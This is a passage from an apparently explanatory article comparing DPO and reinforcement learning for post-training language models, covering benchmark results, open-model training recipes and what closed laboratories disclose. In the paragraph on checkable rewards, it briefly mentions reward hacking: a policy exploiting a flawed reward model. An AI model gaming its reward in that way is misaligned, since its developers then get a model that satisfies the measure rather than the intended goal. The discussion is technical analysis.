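| SimPO | 38.7% | 26.7% |

Reinforcement learning beat DPO by 8.9 points on the kind of problem used in training, but the lead disappeared on harder problems. The lead also depended on the version of GRPO, since two others scored 39.6% and 5.2% on GSM8K, both below DPO. In a model with half a billion parameters, DPO beat SGRPO by 1.5 points.

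The methods used the same model family and training problems, but SGRPO used about eight times as much compute as DPO, which favours reinforcement learning. Every method also used the same learning rate. This is not fair tuning, because the best rate differs by method, and it is hard to say which method it favours. Li was unable to run reinforcement learning on models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, so the study does not show whether SGRPO would keep its lead in larger models.

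Li also found that rankings among the offline methods changed with model size. SimPO was worst at 1.5 billion parameters and best at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. But under a more lenient rule for finding the answer in the text, DPO scored 85.0% and SimPO 81.0%, so some of the apparent improvement in reasoning on these tests is better formatting.

None of 19 alternatives to DPO did significantly better than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters. This supports Lambert's view that the choice of loss matters little, though the test could have missed real gains because scores varied by about 2 points between runs, each method had only five runs, and the threshold for statistical significance was strict. One alternative averaged 4.1 points above DPO, but the difference was not significant.

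### Recipes for open models

Developers of open models now mostly use both DPO and reinforcement learning, at different stages. The main earlier exception is Llama 3, which had no separate reinforcement learning stage, according to Meta's 2024 report. Meta used iterative DPO with human labellers. In each of six rounds of post-training, it collected new human comparisons on its latest models, used a reward model to pick good samples for supervised fine-tuning, and then applied DPO. Meta said that DPO needed less compute than PPO for large models and did better on tests of following instructions.

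Tülu 3, which Ai2 released later that year, set a different pattern of supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Language models labelled its preference pairs. Lambert says in *Lecture 6*, the DPO lecture in his post-training course, that it helped to include some responses from the model being trained, which fits the experiments on fresh outputs. He says several later models also used DPO.

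| Model | Released | Preference stage |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 3 | July 2025 | DPO on reasoning traces after supervised fine-tuning |
| OLMo 3 (Ai2) | November 2025 | DPO on reasoning traces after supervised fine-tuning |
| LFM2 (Liquid AI) | November 2025 | Length-normalised DPO on partly fresh samples, before a final stage with checkable rewards |
| Nemotron 3 (NVIDIA) | December 2025 | One offline stage that combines DPO with a loss on single responses, using data scored by a reward model |

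For OLMo 3, Ai2 built preference pairs from two outside models of very different ability. For example, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected response. This approach, called delta learning, is based on the idea that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them. It saves work because developers can use model size to pick the preferred response instead of judging each pair.

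It also seems to contradict Tang and colleagues, who found that a large gap in quality didn't help much by itself and that responses from a better policy made poor training data. The results may differ because OLMo 3 had already been trained on the outputs of many other models during supervised fine-tuning, so such responses were closer to its own. Lambert says DPO works well in recipes like this, which rely heavily on imitating other models.

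Checkable rewards changed what developers use reinforcement learning for. InstructGPT learned people's preferences through reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 and LFM2 learn them through DPO, then use reinforcement learning for tasks such as maths, where a program can mark the answer. The usual objection to reinforcement learning, that the policy exploits a flawed reward model, is weaker for these tasks, so the extra compute is easier to justify.

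The order also makes sense because reinforcement learning with a checker needs problems that the policy already solves sometimes. If less compute-intensive training first raises the success rate on a problem from 1% to 10%, the chance that at least one of eight samples is correct rises from about 8% to 57%.

Lambert hypothesizes that DPO leads to a good model but not the best one, and that most laboratories now have the engineering staff to do something better. His hypothesis is informed, since he helped write both the Tülu 3 report and *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, but his most recent example dates from December 2025, and training recipes change quickly.

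### What closed laboratories don't disclose

Xu and colleagues described ChatGPT and Claude as products of PPO, and people often repeat this. This was a reasonable reading of what OpenAI and Anthropic had published about their early models, but it is weak evidence about current ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now describe their post-training only in general terms, such as reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback. They generally don't publish the loss or algorithm used at each stage, the number of comparisons or who made them, the design of the reward models, or the share of compute used for preference training.

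Laboratories that train very large models also keep their internal comparisons private. They have probably tested DPO against reinforcement learning, with both methods properly tuned, at sizes far beyond the 34 billion parameters in Xu and colleagues' study. Outsiders see only the finished model and can't tell from its behaviour which loss produced it. DPO seldom appears in these companies' announcements, but that is therefore poor evidence that they don't use it.
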